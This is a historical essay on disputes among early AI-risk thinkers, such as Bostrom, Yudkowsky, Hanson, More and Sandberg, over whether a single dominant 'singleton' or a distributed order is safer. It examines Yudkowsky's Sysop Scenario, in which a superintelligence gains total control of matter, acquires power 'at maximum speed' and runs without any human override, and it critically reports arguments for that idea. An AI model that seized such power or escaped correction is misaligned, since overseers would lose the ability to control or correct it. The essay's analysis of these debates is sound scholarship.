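# Strategic disagreements among early AI-risk researchers: one dominant system or a distributed order

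## Who the early AI-risk researchers were and what they disagreed about

From the 1990s to about 2015, a small group of transhumanists, economists, philosophers and programmers argued about how humanity could safely get through the arrival of machines smarter than people. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) describes transhumanism as a loosely defined movement that studies and evaluates the opportunities technology offers for enhancing human beings. The group's central dispute was whether the long-run future would be safer with a single decision-making agency at the top or with many powers that check and trade with one another. Their disputes about speed, secrecy, regulation, values and the best order of inventions depended on this question, and most took place on mailing lists and blogs.

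On 22 November 1998, Bostrom, then in the philosophy department of the London School of Economics, sorted people into the two camps in a message to the Extropians e-mail list. The thread had started with artificial life, a kind of computer simulation in which programs compete and reproduce. The programmer Hal Finney had described simulations in which trivial strategies took over, so the designers kept adding ad hoc rules to get anything lively. In *Delicate complexity?*, Bostrom (1998) argued that people adjust a simulation until it stops boring them, and that for the same reason they may overestimate the chance that the far future will be complex. He wrote that Anders Sandberg, Robin Hanson and perhaps Max More tended to see "lots of checks and balances in the nature of things", with tradeoffs and diminishing returns guaranteeing that many strategies coexist. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other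 "extreme singularians", and to some extent Bostrom himself, thought posthuman society might be more brittle and could easily end up in some simple state, such as a universe turned into one giant pleasure-machine. Bostrom expected this difference to be one of the basic dimensions of transhumanist thinking.

Yudkowsky (1998) answered within the hour. He accepted the label of extremist and restated his position that posthuman society would be either maximally complex or maximally simple, and that any checks and balances in it would differ from the ones people know. He argued that evolved observers are biased because life evolves only in the rare places where forces nearly cancel out. They therefore notice balanced competition and overlook the overwhelming forces and runaway feedback that prevail elsewhere. Later that evening, Finney (1998) suggested more cautiously that a simple strategy usually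 dominates at first when evolution enters a new realm. He thought complexity would arrive only if many kinds of reproducing entity had time to compete, and he was unsure they would.

Hanson (1998) replied on 8 December that Bostrom had not captured his opinion well, because he was unsure how much complexity the long term would hold. He expected continuity, because the world was already very complex, he saw no transition sudden enough to wipe that complexity away, and existing capital gave everyone a reason to stay compatible with older versions of things. Bostrom had credited him with a faith that nature tends to balance, which is hard to test. Hanson's actual claim was about how suddenly economies change, which can be tested against evidence, and a good part of his later quarrel with Yudkowsky was about that question.

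### The places and the people

The Extropians e-mail list had grown out of a magazine, *Extropy*. According to Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* (2000), Max More and a co-editor who called himself T.O. Morrow printed fifty copies of the first issue in 1988. The list followed in 1991 and the first conference in 1994. More had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of Southern California in 1995. His movement used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, and Yudkowsky (1998) described Extropianism to a newcomer as the philosophy centred on technological advance. Goertzel, a sympathetic critic, thought its politics made it distinctive. Most Extropians were radical libertarians who wanted little or no government, and their published principles favoured the decentralisation of power.

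A proposal for one supreme authority was therefore going to be unpopular there. But a person's politics did not determine which side they took. Goertzel reports that Yudkowsky was also a libertarian, and that Yudkowsky attributed this partly to his childhood, when loving and well-meaning adults had harmed him through lack of understanding. Yudkowsky still came to favour a single guardian for the world.

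The other meeting place of the 1990s was the Foresight Institute, which K. Eric Drexler and Christine Peterson founded in California in 1986. Drexler, an engineer with a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made molecular nanotechnology famous, the idea of machines that build objects atom by atom. The group now had two candidates, AI and nanotechnology, for an invention that might give its first owner power over everyone else. When Bostrom later wrote about arms races with nanotechnological weapons, he cited a paper from a Foresight conference.

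Hanson organised the first attempt to make the group debate one topic at a time. He had trained in physics and then in social science, and in 1998 he held a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley; he later became an economist at George Mason University. The topic he chose was the "singularity", as conceived by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer who had argued in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would soon end the human era. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that Hanson invited 34 people to comment, among them Freeman Dyson, I.J. Good and Marvin Minsky, and that 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and the discussion was open to anyone on the Extropians list from 6 to 20 September.

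*A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprints comments, some of which help to explain how Bostrom came to group people as he did two months after the comments first appeared. Max More expected a "surge" rather than a singularity, because a superintelligence would need money and would have to work with slower people and organisations. Anders Sandberg doubted that any technology could give its first owner unlimited power, and pointed out that the United States built nuclear weapons first but failed to control their development worldwide.

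The symposium failed to stay focused, as Hanson admitted. In the selected posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge reduced his thesis to two claims: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and progress after it would be harder to understand than any before. Beyond that, he offered scenarios. Hanson gave up, writing "Uncle", and complained that the Singularity meant little more than big changes after superhumans arrive. Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the Singularity appears to each man according to his profession. The economist sees another revolution proceeding at a rapid but knowable pace, while the "cognitive engineer", Yudkowsky himself, sees intelligence tearing down the foundations of the world. Yudkowsky wrote that each had an amateur's grasp of the others' fields and trusted his own above all, which is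 also a fair description of the next fifteen years.

Yudkowsky was nineteen at the time and had no formal training beyond his early teens. He proposed to build a "seed AI", a moderately intelligent program that could make itself steadily smarter by rewriting its own code. Goertzel writes that discussions on a mailing list Yudkowsky ran led to the Singularity Institute. The institute was founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. Around the time of its founding, Yudkowsky set up the SL4 list, named after "shock level four", the top of his scale for how startling a technological prospect is.

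Ben Goertzel, who had a doctorate in mathematics and ran AI companies, argued for building general AI in the open. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who wrote software for visualising scientific data, pressed for public regulation. Longtime participants posted on more than one mailing list. On the Extropians list in August 2001, Sandberg complained that Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, in which a friendly superintelligence acts as an operating system for matter, was easy to state only because its complexity was hidden inside the machine. When Bostrom announced an essay in 2004 on evolutionary paths that end in dystopia, Wilson (2004) welcomed it on SL4 as a fuller version of what he had been trying to say there.

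Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Sandberg, a Swede with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, joined him, and Hanson became a research associate. In November 2006, Hanson and Yudkowsky began writing on a shared blog, Overcoming Bias, which the institute sponsored. There, in 2008, they held a long debate on whether one AI project could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky's own institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), whose front matter describes him as the foremost researcher in his subject.

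In 2009 Yudkowsky's half of the blog became the starting point for LessWrong, a community site where anyone could post. Carl Shulman's work belongs mainly to this last period. He had studied philosophy and then law, worked at the Singularity Institute and later with the Oxford group, and applied economic and strategic reasoning to questions the others had often settled by intuition.

### The words they used

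Bostrom was using the word "singleton" by 1998. In a post of 8 September that year, he defined it as a power that faces no external competition. He warned Yudkowsky that this did not mean the end of all competition, since a singleton could choose to keep a tooth-and-claw ecology inside itself. By 20 September the term was common enough on the list for Mitchell Porter to announce that he had confirmed the "singleton thesis" by flipping a coin. On 22 November Bostrom wrote that he was still looking for a really good definition. He said the concept did not imply a unity of mind and had more to do with global efficiency, though he did not specify efficiency for what purpose. A wasteful race to colonise space, of the kind Hanson had modelled, would be incompatible with it.

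In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify. So would a superintelligent machine, if nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans, or an "upload", a human mind transferred to a computer, that grew superintelligent and took over. Two of Bostrom's other examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, and he counts the values and everyone who holds them as an "agency" in a broad sense.

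The other is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose followers of the code must give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people have adopted it and can tell who complies, outsiders are better off adopting it too, so it spreads until it is universal. If the code is also prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, Bostrom calls the result a singleton.

World government is thus only one kind of singleton, and a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or aliens were within its reach. A singleton could contain many different agents who pursue their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, or it could be a machine that enforces a few background conditions and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which separate parties each act sensibly but together produce a result that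 none of them wants.

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" holds that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he thought it more likely true than not. Because the definition of a singleton covers so many arrangements, the hypothesis is easier to believe but less useful as a guide to what to hope for or prevent. A libertarian who dreads a machine overlord might be content with a universal code against aggression, though both could count as singletons. Two people who reject "the singleton" may have different things in mind, so it helps to ask which version each writer is defending or attacking.

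The alternative is a distributed order, a world in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule all the others. Later writers call it multipolar, and the present system of states is an example. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for a lot of variety inside it, and rival powers under the same pressures may grow alike, so a distributed order is not necessarily more diverse.

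Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. It is fast if it lasts hours to weeks and slow if it lasts years or decades. In the 1998 discussion, Vinge already distinguished a "hard" from a "soft" takeoff, and his favourite scenario was a very hard one arising from finely distributed computer systems. Yudkowsky claimed there that with computing power equal to a human brain and "a Manhattan Project" behind him, he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between one hour and one year later. This was only his judgement of his own abilities, but the figures show how short a takeoff he had in mind when Hanson was talking about continuity.

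Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving AI with goals designed to stay beneficial to humanity. He adopted this aim after reversing his earlier position. In his comment for the symposium, he said his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. He called it dangerous to program an AI with arbitrary goals and expected superintelligences to work out the ultimate good for themselves. In his own comment, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would keep its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. The two still disagreed in December, when Bostrom rejected Yudkowsky's premise that nobody knows what the objective morality is. The November post had grouped both men together as believers in a brittle future, but they disagreed about whether anyone needed to choose that future's purpose.

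"Em" is Hanson's term for a brain emulation, a human mind copied into software from a scan detailed enough to reproduce how the brain works. Ems offered a way to build very capable machines without understanding intelligence. Because software is easy to copy, they also raised the prospect of an economy crowded with competing minds.

The parties divided on these questions:

- Is the long-run future safer under a singleton or under a distributed order?
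- Should governments regulate the dangerous technologies, should humanity give them up, or should a temporary guardian hold them back?
- Could one AI project outrun the rest of the world?
- Would open competition among posthuman minds destroy what people value?
- Should researchers publish their work on advanced AI or keep it secret, and which course makes a race less likely?
- Whose aims should a dominant system serve?
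- Which should come first: self-improving AI, brain emulation, or AI that remains a tool?

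## The case for a single dominant order

In March 2000 Yudkowsky reopened an old argument on the Extropians list with a member who signed himself D. den Otter. Den Otter expected advanced technology to kill nearly everybody sooner or later. He planned to gather a group of people, upload them all at the same moment and get into space. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) urged him instead to back a single machine, which he called the Sysop Mind. A sysop, or system operator, was the person who ran a shared computer.

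### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky wanted uploaded minds to deal with matter much as an ordinary program deals with a disk. The program cannot write to the disk directly. It sends a request to the operating system through a fixed set of permitted calls, called an application programming interface (API), and the operating system carries out the request or returns an error. Den Otter could make himself as intelligent as he liked, but he would probably reach the outside world only through a "Sysop API", which would refuse any request that harmed others. The Sysop would therefore have to stay more intelligent than every mind it served. Yudkowsky doubted that this would feel constricting, because any goal that did not contradict the Sysop's own would be as easy to achieve as if one were the Sysop.

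Yudkowsky gave more detail when list members pressed him in March 2001. People would own their "computronium", meaning matter arranged for computing, but an attempt to use it to violate someone's rights would produce an error. Justin Corwin asked whether he could simulate some minds of roughly human level for a game theory experiment, let most of them come to harm, and delete them at the end. Yudkowsky answered that a simulation detailed enough to contain real persons would contain citizens, so Corwin would have to use a less detailed model. Corwin then asked why he could not just leave. Yudkowsky replied that his starship would be made of matter from the solar system, all of it "SysopMatter", and that its tools would produce more. He added that unmodified human bodies could probably stay free of SysopMatter, and that nobody would notice any of this until they tried to harm someone without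 consent.

The Sysop would enforce few prohibitions, but its power would be total and no one could escape it. Gordon Worley (2001), in *Sysop vs. Liberty*, called this a cage and said he would rather live free at the risk of destruction. Yudkowsky had told another critic, Eugene Leitl, that he was proposing a Sysop "instructed to be friendly while preserving individual rights", and that this was the best world he could attempt to create, though he did not see it as a plan for a perfect society. In 2000 he still thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind might discover an objective morality, and the instructions were a fallback that would apply only if it found none.

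Yudkowsky's argument for accepting such a guardian started from den Otter's wish to survive. Suppose a thousand people upload themselves and grow on independent hardware. If the laws of physics give defence an absolute advantage over attack, they are all safe, but Yudkowsky thought the history of weapons made that extremely unlikely. If attack has the advantage, they fight until one mind owns everything. Yet a mind with the whole solar system would not enjoy itself a thousand times as much as a mind with a thousandth of it, so by fighting, each would be risking everything for little gain. "You need a peace treaty," he wrote. No human could be the judge, because humans and minds derived from them are not known to be transparent or trustworthy, and a committee of humans would be no better. The thousand would therefore build a machine, the Sysop, to keep the peace and divide the resources equally.

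The next day he estimated that if a thousand would-be Powers, his word for superintelligent beings, fought each other, each would have a 0.1 per cent chance of winning, against perhaps 30 per cent for a trusted Sysop. He told the list to ignore instincts and emotions and ask only which number was larger.

The 0.1 per cent is one divided by a thousand, which is correct only if the contenders are evenly matched and fight until one is left. Yudkowsky did not derive the 30 per cent, but the exact figure hardly matters if the fight is unavoidable, because even a Sysop with a 1 per cent chance would be ten times better. It matters a great deal if the contenders might reach a settlement that lasts and protects them all. If the chance of such a settlement is *c*, each contender survives with probability *c* + (1 − *c*)/1000, and a Sysop with a 30 per cent chance is the better bet only while *c* is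 below about 30 per cent. Yudkowsky in effect set *c* at zero. He held that mutual deterrence would fail for nanotechnology and for superintelligent minds, and that even the Andromeda galaxy was not far enough away to escape a hostile Power.

### Why a human institution was only a "way-station"

In September 2000 Alex Bokov suggested a guardian made of people, the "Earthweb", a worldwide network of markets and reputations named after a novel by Marc Stiegler. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, granted that such a network could combine more flashes of genius than any individual, but thought the difficulty lay in cooperation, or "enforcement", rather than cleverness. A guardian has to think of a good plan, invent the technology to carry it out, and make sure that people use the technology only for that plan. He expected a public, distributed network to fail mainly at the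 last of these. A superintelligence could build new technologies quickly and use them under one set of motives.

Bokov asked why an operating system for matter should enforce orders less well when they come from a human consensus expressed through markets than when they come from an AI. Yudkowsky answered that control over matter was too much power for any human group, "even (or especially) an entire planetary group of humans", because even benevolent people are not intelligent enough to use it well. He added that the enforcing system would itself have to be superintelligent, or somebody would write a superintelligence that broke into it. Programmers could not yet secure the Java sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, he argued, and Bokov was asking them to secure a solar system. Yudkowsky accepted that humans had to make the decisions until superintelligence arrived. He thought an Earthweb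 might help until then, but could never be "anything more than a way-station".

Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop. Yudkowsky had considered giving its programmers an override but decided against it, because he thought the anxiety it would cause everyone else outweighed the danger of not having one. He believed that if the Sysop did not turn on people in its first few hours, they would be safe forever. He thought that people abuse power because evolution rewarded ancestors who did, and that a designed mind would not share that history.

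*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a near-book-length design study, was more explicit about how much depends on this belief. It uses "Transition Guide" for a Friendly AI that has passed the human level and must decide how much of the future to settle, and whether to acquire great power at all. Yudkowsky thought it should acquire that power at maximum speed, but he called this verdict "strictly contingent" on the claim that only humans are corruptible by power. The evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect that a machine would not crave dominance as a chieftain does, but no reason to expect that its goals would be the ones its builders meant to give it. In March 2000, Yudkowsky and den Otter had agreed that an AI's motives were a coin flip.

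### What Yudkowsky junked and what he kept

On 6 December 2001, members of the list were arguing about whether a post-singularity world would share power democratically or delegate it to "overlords" who grant favours. Yudkowsky lost patience and wrote in capital letters that the Sysop Scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity, the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI. He ended, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." He did this because he could not explain the scenario to a substantial minority of people, "including Extropian Elders", and he did not say that the argument was wrong. He complained that some piece of mental machinery made these people picture the Sysop as a supreme tribal chief, whatever he told them about the differences between machine minds and human ones.

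A few minutes later Yudkowsky forwarded a message he had written for SL4, which set out what remained of the argument. He wrote that posthuman minds may fight a catastrophic war if they can keep motives that make them hostile to one another. Because this problem has at least one comprehensible solution, he thought nobody should present it as unsolvable, though a better solution might turn up or the problem might never arise. Worley had by then proposed a "Unix Scenario", in which the underlying rules of reality run without any conscious mind behind them. Yudkowsky thought it less frightening to people but also less plausible. He now called the Sysop "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", and said the first Friendly superintelligence would determine whether the world needed one.

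Even this was not new. In March 2001 Jim Fehlinger had worried that a Sysop might go wrong over an eternity of service. Yudkowsky had replied that a Sysop was simply a Friendly superintelligence that had decided this arrangement served people best, and that it would drop the role if the arrangement failed and never take it on if the arrangement proved unnecessary. In December he gave up the name and the way he had presented the idea, but kept his reasoning about war and enforcement.

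The retreat also made the position harder to argue with. Brian Atkins, speaking for the Singularity Institute, told SL4 that it was "not about building a Sysop". He said the institute wanted to build a seed mind with a low risk of turning unfriendly, and that if the mind stayed Friendly, it would not choose to become anything that was not worth the risk. Jeff Bone, who called the project the best shot available, replied on 7 December that this looked tautological. Critics could object to specific features of a proposed government of the solar system, but they could do much less with a promise that a good machine would choose well. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky gave a fuller account of what such a machine should aim at.

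### Bostrom's four problems

Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by starting from coordination problems rather than from a machine. In his 2005 note on singletons, a write-up of informal remarks from 2002, he named four such problems that a world with many independent agencies at the top might be unable to solve.

The most familiar of Bostrom's worries is the arms race. Weapons based on nanotechnology might destroy civilisation, and a race to build them is expensive even if nobody uses them. The second is a race to colonise space, which Hanson had modelled and which could use up resources that everyone might otherwise have shared. The third is extreme inequality, where one state, elite or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm the rest of humanity or take most of the available resources. The last, which Bostrom discusses in another paper, is that evolution could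 lead to a dystopia. The minds that reproduce fastest may not be the ones worth having, and a singleton could change which traits help minds reproduce.

The item on inequality differs from the others because a singleton could be both a result of the contest and a remedy for the inequality. Bostrom points out that the winner of such a contest might well form a singleton, but he answers that one created beforehand could have distributed the benefits more fairly. His answer makes the timing and manner of a singleton's creation as important as its existence, and it counts against the plan of winning the race first and being generous afterwards.

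He acknowledges that a singleton has drawbacks. When a state goes bad, its neighbours can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as an example to its reformers, and their inventions eventually filter in. A bad singleton has no neighbours to do this, so "all the eggs are in one basket." A good singleton might reduce the hazard by deliberately keeping a variety of societies inside itself, but that protection depends on its being good. Some singletons would also add layers of bureaucracy that waste more than coordination saves. Trying to impose a singleton by force on powers able to resist could be disastrous, though he adds that trying to prevent one could also be harmful and risky.

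He thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form, and he treats whether it would be good as a separate question. His evidence is partly historical. People once lived in bands, then in chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now they also have multinational organisations and regional alliances. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might carry this trend further, while widespread cryptography might hold back singletons that rely on central control. A singleton might form if one project gained a decisive lead and stopped others from catching up, or if support for one grew after a catastrophe, as the League of Nations and the United Nations grew out of two world wars. He thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable once formed.

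The historical trend is weaker support than it looks. Political units have grown larger partly because they were rivals, and the final merger would end that rivalry. Palladium's *god hates singletons* (2023) makes a related argument that minds and polities hold together only while they act against outside resistance, and soon fall back into internal conflict without it, so a stable and fully unified ruler may be impossible. All its evidence comes from humans and human societies. Yudkowsky had told Leitl in 2000 that he no more expected the parts of a distributed Sysop to develop conflicting motives than to arrive at different laws of arithmetic. He did not show that they would agree, and both positions extrapolate from minds that people know to minds that nobody had built. If Palladium is right, a singleton would not last, which would remove much of the benefit in Bostrom's argument but also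 the worst of the danger.

### "Singletons Rule OK"

The argument came up again when Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog. On 29 November 2008, Hanson attacked talk of "total tech wars", in which each side believes that the other wants complete victory and therefore stops cooperating. Yudkowsky (2008) replied the next day in *Singletons Rule OK* that whether a technology is winner-take-all is a fact about technology, not a moral stance. Such a technology gives some local group or machine the option of forming a singleton, but does not determine whether they do so or what they then do to everyone else.

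He then explained why he found the alternative "obviously abhorrent". In the scenario he described, many agents have "root permissions on matter", meaning unlimited control over it, like a computer owner's control over files. Any of them could attack any other, so all of them must use vast amounts of energy and order on defence and deterrence. Without a central system of property rights, they also race to seize unclaimed resources, and most of their descendants end up as frontier replicators whose lives consist of grabbing resources to send out more seeds. Most of a universe that could have held safe and happy people is wasted.

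The second half of the argument concerns cruelty. Yudkowsky described a septillion captive minds running on a computer that uses the whole output of a star. Its owner, the mental descendant of a serial killer, defends it against all rescuers. Yudkowsky argued that any future that successfully forbids slavery or child abuse must have some way to stop agents from doing certain things with their own computing power. A world of fully sovereign powers has no way to do this. The example is lurid, but it shows a problem that the usual arguments for a balance of power leave out, which is that a balance protects the powers from one another but does nothing for the people inside them.

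Hanson agreed it was not obvious that people would reject a singleton if they could choose its kind, but he objected to how a project would bring one about. Telling the world that the project's AI will take over sounds like a declaration of total war, and if AIs cannot in fact take over easily, the announcement could start a serious conflict needlessly. Yudkowsky answered that he was writing a computer program and had not stabbed anybody. But Hanson's point did not depend on Yudkowsky's intentions, since other powers would respond to what they feared. The economist James Miller suggested that the two men were discussing different periods, Hanson the economy after brain emulation and Yudkowsky the world after an intelligence explosion. On Miller's reading, both could be right if the gap between those events was long.

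A comment below the post added a consideration that neither man had raised. It was almost certainly by Carl Shulman, because Hanson addressed "Carl" when he answered remarks about his values. Shulman noticed that Hanson seemed committed to the ethical view that what counts is satisfying preferences, while Yudkowsky expected that he might change his own moral views if he knew more. Shulman argued that this kind of uncertainty favours a singleton, because many moralities need one for a good outcome, and because a singleton can dissolve itself if it proves to be a mistake, whereas nobody can recall a wave of replicators once it is spreading between the stars.

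The physical half of Shulman's argument is hard to dispute, but the political half is less secure, because a singleton can dissolve itself only if whoever controls it wants to. Bostrom thought surveillance and mind control could make a singleton permanent, and they could do so for a bad one as well as a good one. Fehlinger had asked in 2001 whether all the Sysop's clients could decide unanimously to leave it. Yudkowsky's reply did not address the question, though he allowed for an escape by lifeboat if the alternative was extinction. Shulman's argument therefore favours a singleton that its members can end, which is a much narrower goal than a singleton of any kind.

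### Ruler or treaty

Much of this case is about enforcement, and some kinds of enforcement do not need a ruler. Yudkowsky's 2008 post mentions binding agreements, made in advance, that the parties police by examining one another's source code or by continuous monitoring. He had been more dismissive in 2000, when a list member called sayke asked to *be* the peace pact. Yudkowsky replied that he could not see sayke's source code and almost certainly would not trust it if he could. The need for a ruler depends largely on whether one mind can verify what another will do, which is a technical question. If it can, an arms race calls for inspectors and a joint force strong enough to stop a cheat. But if verification is impossible and attack has the advantage, a treaty fails at the first surprise attack, so somebody has to control the weapons beforehand.

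The race into space limits the time for reaching an agreement. While the parties all live around one star, they can agree on property rights or on a long postponement, which would also preserve the freedom to change course that Shulman valued. Ships that leave have to carry safeguards that enforce the terms, and SysopMatter was one way to arrange that. A treaty could require similar safeguards in every ship without putting one mind in charge, provided that nobody launches early.

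To limit inequality, competitors could easily promise to share while nobody knows who will win, but holding the winner to that promise would be hard. A machine that carries out the promise would help only if its builders had not designed it to serve themselves. Harmful evolution is even harder to control by agreement, because a single group that ignores limits on reproduction could outgrow everyone who respects them, so the limits would have to be universal and permanent. An agreement that strong might well count as a singleton under Bostrom's definition, even with nobody in command.

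Preventing hidden cruelty would require the most work from a machine. In the 2008 comments, a participant named Russell proposed a solution without a singleton, in which a hundred concerned neighbours point star-powered lasers at the torturer to force him to stop. Yudkowsky asked how the neighbours would know about the torture, since nobody can detect tortured minds from the light that a structure reflects. Russell thought a healthy society could demand verifiable accounts of roughly how its members used their resources. Shulman doubted that minds shaped by ruthless competition would spend resources to punish cruelty to strangers, and Russell answered that the punishers could seize some of the offender's property. Inspectors would also have to tell a simulation that contains persons from one that does not, which was the difficulty in Corwin's experiment. They would need machine judgement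 to do this because no human court could manage the scale. But the judging machine would not also need to own all the matter, and several independent inspectors could check one another.

Russell also complained that if a shared moral code counts as a singleton, humanity already has one and nobody would object to keeping it. He had a point, because the need for some rules that bind everyone is much easier to defend than the need for a machine that rules. The case for a ruling machine depends on Yudkowsky's claim that no human group is fit to hold the power of enforcement. In 2000 Yudkowsky told Bokov that the whole population of the planet was the last group to trust with the root account, but by 2008 he had relaxed his claim. He wrote that if no AI could improve itself fast enough to take over, he would try for uploads living under a "centralized Constitutional operating system", with majority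 vote controlling the root account.

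## The case for many independent powers

The Extropians had a general argument against central control almost a decade before Yudkowsky proposed the Sysop. In *Order Without Orderers*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy*, More (1991) reasoned that people who wanted to remake the human condition with powerful technologies had a duty to consider what should constrain them. The constraint he proposed was respect for "spontaneous order", an idea he drew from the economist Friedrich Hayek.

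### Order without a designer

Nobody designs a spontaneous order, although somebody may have created the conditions for it. More's examples include languages, crystals, living species and free markets. He contrasted them with constructed orders such as cars and computer programs, which serve their planners' purposes and can be only as complicated as the planners can manage. A market has no purpose of its own, but any number of people can pursue their purposes within it. More did not claim that spontaneous orders suit every task. Writing a paper requires planning, for example, and he expected a free society to contain many smaller planned orders.

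More's main evidence was economic. A central planner would need to know what everyone wants and can do. People may refuse to say, and much of what they know is skill that they cannot put into words. Government statistics contain errors and are out of date by the time they appear. Prices pass on the relevant part of each person's knowledge, so nobody needs to understand the whole economy. He thought planners would fail however much computing power they had. If he was right, this would count against a superintelligent planner as well as a ministry.

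He found the same pattern inside computers. Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller had proposed "agoric" systems, in which programs bid against one another for memory and disk space and pay more when demand is high. No program can alter another's internal workings, which gives each something like a property right. More says that Miller and Drexler also suggested that such a market could reward the parts of an artificial neural network that contribute to its success. An advanced AI might then itself be a distributed order with no central planner. The market would still need an underlying system to stop one program from overwriting another.

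More's politics followed from this. He wanted to abolish the American Food and Drug Administration and the laws against genetic and neurochemical self-modification, so that people could experiment on themselves as long as they left others free to do the same. Groups with different tastes could try out different societies in space habitats. He also expected longer lives to make people more peaceful. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's work on repeated games, players cooperate more when they expect to meet again. People who live for centuries and can look up one another's records would therefore have strong reasons to cooperate.

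The argument is weaker against the Sysop than it might seem. More's market works only while people respect one another's bodies and property, and he left open whether that requires a state. The Sysop would have enforced something close to More's own rule against interference, without planning anyone's life. More did not address violations that nobody survives. The threat of a boycott can deter a swindler, but not someone who releases a weapon that kills everybody, because nobody would be left to boycott them.

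### Bokov's Earthweb

More also praised Hanson's design for a market in which people would bet on disputed scientific and technical questions, such as when nanotechnology would arrive. Careless bettors would lose money, and policymakers could treat the odds as a consensus. In 2000, Bokov proposed the Earthweb, which would also have used markets and reputations to govern dangerous technology.

Bokov accepted that Yudkowsky's AI could do everything an Earthweb could. But he argued that an Earthweb would be easier to build, would be friendly to human goals by definition, and might be enough to prevent a runaway technological disaster.

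Yudkowsky replied that the Earthweb would be "only as friendly as it is smart" and could make stupid mistakes, especially when it first faced an emotionally charged issue. He had read Stiegler's novel and Hanson's paper on betting markets, but still expected its first versions to produce six billion people "shouting their prejudices at top volume". He thought more highly of collaborative filtering, which uses many people's judgements to sort information, but would not count on it to change public opinion in time. He had already dropped two of his own plans, to run an AI across the internet and to build one through an open-source industry, because they could go wrong in too many ways. He doubted that the Earthweb could even hold the planet together until enhanced humans arrived.

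Bokov's "by definition" is too strong, since a network that weighs money and reputation favours those who have them. Betting markets will also tend to understate the risk he had in mind, because a trader who correctly predicts the end of the world cannot collect.

However, Yudkowsky's distrust of human judgement also applied to his own project, because a few human programmers would have had to give the Sysop its first goals. Bokov's network would have exposed their decision to more critics. The network's mistakes would also have been easier to reverse than a mistake in the goals of a machine with no override.

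### Sandberg's objections to a benevolent ruler

On 3 August 2001, Sandberg made a more technical case on the Extropians list, and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute answered it point by point. Atkins had written earlier that day that matter must eventually come under someone's control. He did not want to spend his life guarding against everyone who could not be trusted with nanotechnology and AI, and he asked what stable state was possible other than a Sysop or total death.

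Sandberg answered that "stable states are dead states." He preferred an ever-growing society in a "self-organised critical state", a term from physics for systems such as a growing sandpile, where most slides are small and a few are large. He expected disasters to happen, but countermeasures to emerge too. Atkins replied that he wanted stability only in a bottom layer of services that would stop a slide towards extinction. He compared this layer to the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what grows on top of it.

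Sandberg's model has a difficulty that Atkins did not raise. In the physicists' versions, slides come in every size up to the whole pile. Such a society should therefore expect a disaster to reach everyone occasionally, unless it spreads out faster than its disasters do.

Sandberg's main objection was that the Sysop was an enlightened despot in a science-fiction setting. A good despot needs accurate information about everybody's preferences. A machine with this information would have to process about as much as the whole society did and grow whenever any other system became more complex. Either the ruler would limit growth, or society would end up inside a system that spent most of its resources monitoring itself.

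Atkins thought the Sysop needed to be only as intelligent as the most complex single mind in its territory. Once it had evaluated a new kind of thing, it would store the "recipe", and it could place copies of itself wherever society expanded. He expected the cost to be relatively stable, like that of electricity or government.

How fast the Sysop's work grows depends on what it has to check. If it can inspect each of *n* agents separately, its work grows in proportion to *n* and takes a constant share of society's resources. But if any two agents might be dangerous in combination, it must check *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A thousand agents make 499,500 pairs and two thousand make 1,999,000, so doubling the population roughly quadruples the work. Sandberg's objection, like More's, is strongest against a ruler that tries to satisfy everybody's preferences. A guardian that only refuses forbidden acts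 needs much less information, although Yudkowsky's wish to protect minds inside simulations would have required it to inspect everyone's computing.

Sandberg also suspected that some threats are undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can establish whether they are dangerous. A guardian would then have to either confine everyone to things it could prove safe, which contradicts the aims of transhumanism, or let some hidden dangers through. Atkins asked for an example and suggested that the Sysop could simulate anything it met that was no bigger than itself. But running a program shows only what it has done so far, and the dangerous step may come later. Atkins could have answered that a Sysop in control of matter does not need to predict every program, because it can refuse harmful requests as they arrive. It would still have to recognise the harm, and Sandberg gave no example of a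 technology whose harm nobody could recognise.

The guardian might also run into something deadly while looking for threats. People could then die because it had denied them the dispersal and freedom that might have saved some of them. Atkins answered that the Sysop would warn everyone it could, and he repeated Yudkowsky's assurance that it would give up its role if the arrangement failed. But a warning is of little use to people who have no defences of their own and nowhere to go. Dispersal protects against accidents and local wars, but not against a hostile superintelligence if Yudkowsky was right that even the Andromeda galaxy is too close to one.

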